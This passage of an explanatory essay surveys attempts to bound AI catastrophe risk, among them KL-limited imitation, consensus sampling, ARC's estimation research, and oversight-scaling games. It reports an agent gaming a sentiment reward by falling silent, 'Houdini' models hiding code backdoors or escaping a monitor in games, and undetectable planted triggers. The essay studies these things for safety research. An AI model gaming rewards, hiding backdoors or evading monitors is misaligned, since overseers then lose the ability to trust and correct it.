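They also looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a program rated the student's replies as positive. The agent could depart from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the program scored as neutral, giving half the maximum reward. Most of the departure came in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, the base model itself predicted more silence. An automated judge rated the base model's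 conversations as better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent fell silent less often but still used most of its budget on silent turns. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer, so the agent probably departed further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Making the conversations longer on the same budget did not reduce the share of silent turns, and with 20 nats the share rose. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence over a task rather than the average per token, because even an average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens.

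A system can be close to an imitator that predicts people well and still do things that no person would do. This problem does not depend on the experiment's model being weak by current standards, or on the theorem's imitator being impossible to build.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives disabling a monitor a probability of 10⁻³ and another gives it zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so limiting how far a system departs from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting how far it departs from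 people. Like the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed for blocking harmful actions, this design requires more computation than anyone can perform. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend approximating it with a few models.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that developers can run. It uses several models, s of which are safe, though nobody knows which. In each round, the method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and calculates how likely each model was to produce it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all the likelihoods. An answer that only one model would give is therefore unlikely to be accepted. If the method has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

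The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With three models, two of which have a risk of 10⁻⁹, and 1,000 rounds, the bound is again 10⁻⁶, even if the third model is malicious. The answer can also leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information, which is about 10 bits here. Both limits apply to a single question, and the risk and leakage can add up over repeated questions. The limits also depend on the safe models not sharing a weakness, but some attacks work on models from many developers.

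### What the caution costs

The inequality that limits a quantilizer's chance of disaster also limits its chance of success. If people would solve a problem with probability 10⁻⁹, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ solves it with probability at most 10⁻⁶. The method is useful when success is much more common than catastrophe in the base distribution. Suppose one attempt in 500 succeeds, one in a billion is catastrophic, and the score reliably ranks successes first. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ will then succeed every time. But if only one attempt in a billion would succeed, as with a proof that mathematicians have failed to find for decades, reliable success requires q to be about 10⁻⁹, and the inequality then allows a probability of catastrophe as high as 1.

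Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, and a system that maximised the score fell over. Quantilizers achieved more of the real goal than maximizers in all three tasks. But simply imitating the human demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilization in two of them, so the added optimisation helped in only one.

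Consensus sampling leaves some questions unanswered. If each round has a 1% chance of accepting an answer, about 90% of questions remain unanswered after ten rounds and about 37% after 100. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little, since a good answer can be worded in many ways and each model has its own tendencies.

Limiting how far a system departs from known behaviour can improve its results. When Prinster and colleagues used their method to design biological molecules, moderate limits helped because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty likewise improved a model trained on an ordinary reward model. But with a reward model that was already cautious about unfamiliar answers, the penalty made the results worse by ruling out good behaviour.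 In that situation, a developer gets a better product by removing the limit, but loses the safety bound inherited from the known behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but say they have no plan for reaching the highest performance. Competition will partly determine whether developers accept that limitation. A company that keeps its system within a factor of a thousand of human behaviour can show a regulator that bound, but a rival without such a limit can sell a system that solves problems no human would.

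## Attempts to build the missing theory

To give a safety margin for AI like the one nuclear physics gave for atmospheric ignition, a theory would have to start from a trained model, or the recipe for training one, and put an upper limit on how often the model would cause a catastrophe in untested situations. Any errors would have to be small or known to overstate the danger, and the calculation would have to be feasible for a model with trillions of parameters.

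Nobody has a theory that gives a safety margin for AI. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who now directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes what is missing. When simulated billiard balls or counts of prime numbers behave unexpectedly, mathematicians and physicists can nearly always explain the result from the underlying mechanism. But the only way to learn how many randomly generated mathematics problems GPT-5.6 will solve is to run it on them.

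### Estimating behaviour from a model's parameters

ARC wants to predict a model's behaviour by analysing its parameters instead of sampling its outputs. Its main tool is the *presumption of independence*, which treats two things as unconnected unless there is a known reason to connect them. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and one output in a million meets each of them. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

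10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, but seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

This is a *heuristic estimate*, not a bound. If a hidden trigger makes all three conditions true at once, the real probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC answers that every such connection between conditions has a cause in the model's structure. An estimator given an *explanation*, a formal description of that structure, could correct its result. The explanation might be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible to people. Outside ARC, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposed a class of neural networks for studying a precise version of the claim that surprising regularities have explanations.

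ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. If someone runs a model on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the squared error is about V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. According to the principle, every type of neural network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, does at least as well in about the same computing time. The estimator must be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it can't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. If it runs a model on 100 inputs and gets the same answer each time, that result is evidence about those 100 inputs only. This rule is meant for models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. ARC expects that an estimator that can match sampling on any network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

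### Outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways of estimating very small probabilities. Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next after a random input. The inputs came from eight sources, such as strings of Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times per source, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

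Two of the methods used importance sampling, but searched for inputs that made the token more likely instead of altering the model. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated into its tail, which Wu and Hilton call *activation extrapolation*. The better of these split the model's internal state, just before the output, into two parts that were uncorrelated across the samples. It then treated the parts as independent, so any first part could be combined with any second part, and 65,536 real states could yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

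All four methods did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method that recombined internal states. The fourth method, which fitted a bell curve, barely improved on giving every token the same probability.

Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search would fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only after a signal nobody can guess, so ARC continues to work on methods that use the model's internals.

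The results also make the methods look better than they are. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real catastrophe. Parulekar and Liu (2026) avoided this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* by using a score that can handle zeros. They also tested a method that divides a rare event into a series of likelier ones. For example, if one internal state in ten passes the first of nine thresholds, and a tenth of the remaining states pass each later one, then one in a billion passes all nine.

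When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the recombination method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to estimate too high. A safety argument needs any errors to be overestimates, but these came from a false assumption of independence, which might not overstate the risk in another model. Both studies also covered only single tokens, while a catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

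### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper studies simple neural networks with random parameters, like those a network has before training. It estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

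The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, made up of *cumulants*, and calculates how each layer changes it. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them usually makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks, but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that on very wide networks with n units per layer, their method can be about n times as fast as sampling, provided the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities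 of rare events. Using about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%.

For these networks, calculation can replace testing, and a theorem bounds the average error. But the networks are untrained, and training can make the higher cumulants, which the method leaves out, important. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the parameters.

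The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks an estimator has to follow a model through training because the finished model's workings might be hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it outputs. Watching the model develop could avoid this problem. However, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the group's researchers, acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC has also spent little time on how to handle real-world inputs or define good behaviour mathematically, and a working estimator would require both.

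Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that neural networks have explanations, but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. In 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders through a public contest. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October.

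### Proofs that weaken as they get shorter

A proof would give a guaranteed bound, unlike a heuristic estimate. The simplest way to prove something about a model is to run it on every possible input, but that would take impossibly long for any large model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried to shorten such proofs by first working out how a model does its task.

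Researchers trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, then copied the number that received the most attention. A proof that uses this knowledge can check inputs in groups instead of going through all 16.8 million sequences one by one.

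| Proof method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 10¹⁴ |
| Analyse its three main parts separately | 95.3% | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Also use the explanation of how it works | 70.2% | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Simplify two of the parts further | 61.0% | 2 × 10⁶ |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the leftover errors | 0.0003% | 4 × 10⁶ |

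All the figures describe models that are right 99.92% of the time. The guarantees weaken because a shorter proof replaces parts of the model with simplified versions, and each simplification leaves small errors. If the researchers cannot explain how those errors combine, they have to assume the worst possible combination. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle, since the worst-case error grows quickly from one part of the model to the next even when the actual errors are small. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also assumed the worst case, but their calculation still left a safety margin.

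These proofs are useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more accurate explanation of a model allows a tighter bound and a shorter proof. But the proofs are far from ruling out a catastrophe. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than 100 million times as large as those in the study.

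### Which solutions training favours

ARC and Gross and colleagues start from a particular model, whereas *singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, predicts which solutions learning will favour. Neural networks are what mathematicians call singular models, because many settings of their parameters give the same behaviour. Much of classical statistics assumes that every setting gives different behaviour.

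The theory describes an idealised learner that considers every setting of the parameters and weights each one by how well it fits n training examples. The learner prefers the group of settings with the lowest *free energy*, which for large n is approximately

n × L + λ × ln n

L is the group's average loss on the examples. The *learning coefficient* λ measures how precisely the parameters must be set. If λ is high, only a tiny proportion of settings come close to the best loss in the group, so the solution counts as complex.

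Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 30. With 19,000 examples, the learner favours the simple solution by more than 1,000 to one. With 21,000, it favours the complex one by more than 50,000 to one. A small increase in data can therefore switch the learner from one solution to another, which might explain why some abilities appear suddenly.

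Researchers have seen such switches in very small networks built to study how models store information. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ while training a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages. The model first learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and later how to continue patterns from earlier in the text. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of larger open language models, and found that estimates of λ closely tracked how far a model could be compressed without losing much performance.

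This is evidence that λ measures something real about neural networks. However, the main theorems concern the idealised learner with a great deal of data. Ordinary training adjusts one set of parameters step by step and may never reach the solution the theory predicts. Researchers estimate λ for models they already have, but the estimate does not show what a model will do. In principle, they could use the theory to compare a model that has the same aims as its developers to one that only behaves well during training. But they would need the loss and λ of both solutions, and nobody knows how to calculate these for a large model before training it.

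### A number for losing control

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, took a more empirical approach. They wanted to know how likely people are to lose control of an AI system much more capable than themselves, and named this probability the *Compton constant* after the story about Arthur Compton and the atomic bomb. (They give Compton's limit as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article.)

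Their subject is *scalable oversight*, in which weaker systems that people trust supervise stronger ones that they don't. They model it as a game between a Guard, the supervisor, and a Houdini that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in both roles:

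- In Mafia, five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify one secret killer by talking and voting.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while the Guard monitors it. A third model tells the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

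They then compared each model's ratings in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer. They assumed skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as possible. Results from a simple counting game roughly fitted this pattern.

The last step was to calculate how well oversight might work in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every stage must succeed, so the calculation multiplies the Guard's chances of winning at each stage, using the number of stages that gives the best result. When the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general rating, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.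 A judge guessing at random would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance.

Engels and colleagues measured who won the individual games, but only calculated how well oversight in stages would work. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, that stages succeed or fail independently, and that a model is trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it in the game. The Houdinis were only following instructions to deceive, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out.

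Backdoor Code shows why a fitted line is less reliable than a law of physics. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The line therefore mostly reflects programming skill, and it should flatten once nearly every backdoor works. Someone who knew only the line would have no reason to expect it to flatten. Bethe, by contrast, relied on laws that explained what would happen outside the tested range.

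Engels and colleagues do not offer their success rates as the Compton constant. They hope that more realistic games will provide an estimate of it, and they show how the estimate would be used. If each new generation of AI has a probability p of escaping control and generations are τ years apart, people still have control after t years with probability

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each generation of AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, p is 10%, and a new generation arrives every six months, the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to a half after about 3.3 years. This result depends on p, and AI researchers' estimates of p range from almost zero to more than a half.

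### What no checker can decide

Some researchers have argued that a complete theory of AI safety is impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in the 1950s, proving that no program can decide, for all programs, any question about what they compute, unless the answer is the same for every program (*Rice's theorem*).

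*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence that is able to run any program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people. For any harmless program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program is harmful only if P stops, so the checker could tell whether P stops. It could do this for every harmless P, which Turing proved impossible. By similar reasoning, no general test can determine whether a program is superintelligent.

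The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program. A safety checker can reject anything it cannot verify. Linux does this with small programs that users ask to run in its core. Its verifier accepts only those it can show will finish and will not touch forbidden memory, so it rejects some harmless programs. Gabriel de Melo and colleagues made a similar point about AI in 2025. They accept that no test can recognise alignment in every possible system, but show that engineers could build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by combining parts that already have proofs. They also propose requiring every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

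Undecidability does not strictly apply to a language model that can read and write only a limited number of tokens, because someone could in principle try every prompt. The obstacle is the amount of computation this would take. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹² different prompts of 100 tokens. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that answering even simple questions about the outputs of a common kind of neural network is NP-hard.

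Results from cryptography are more worrying in practice, because they apply to systems of limited size. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a malicious developer could train a model with a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of testing would find. For some simple types of model, even someone who had the parameters could not find it. The proofs rely on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The developer has to insert the trigger deliberately, so the proofs do not show that ordinary training produces anything similar. But if those assumptions hold, no efficient method can find every hidden danger in every finished model, whoever made it.

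An inspector has more to work with than the finished model alone if they can watch the training, as ARC proposes, or insist on a design that is easy to check. But nobody yet knows how to design a checkable system with the abilities of a leading language model.
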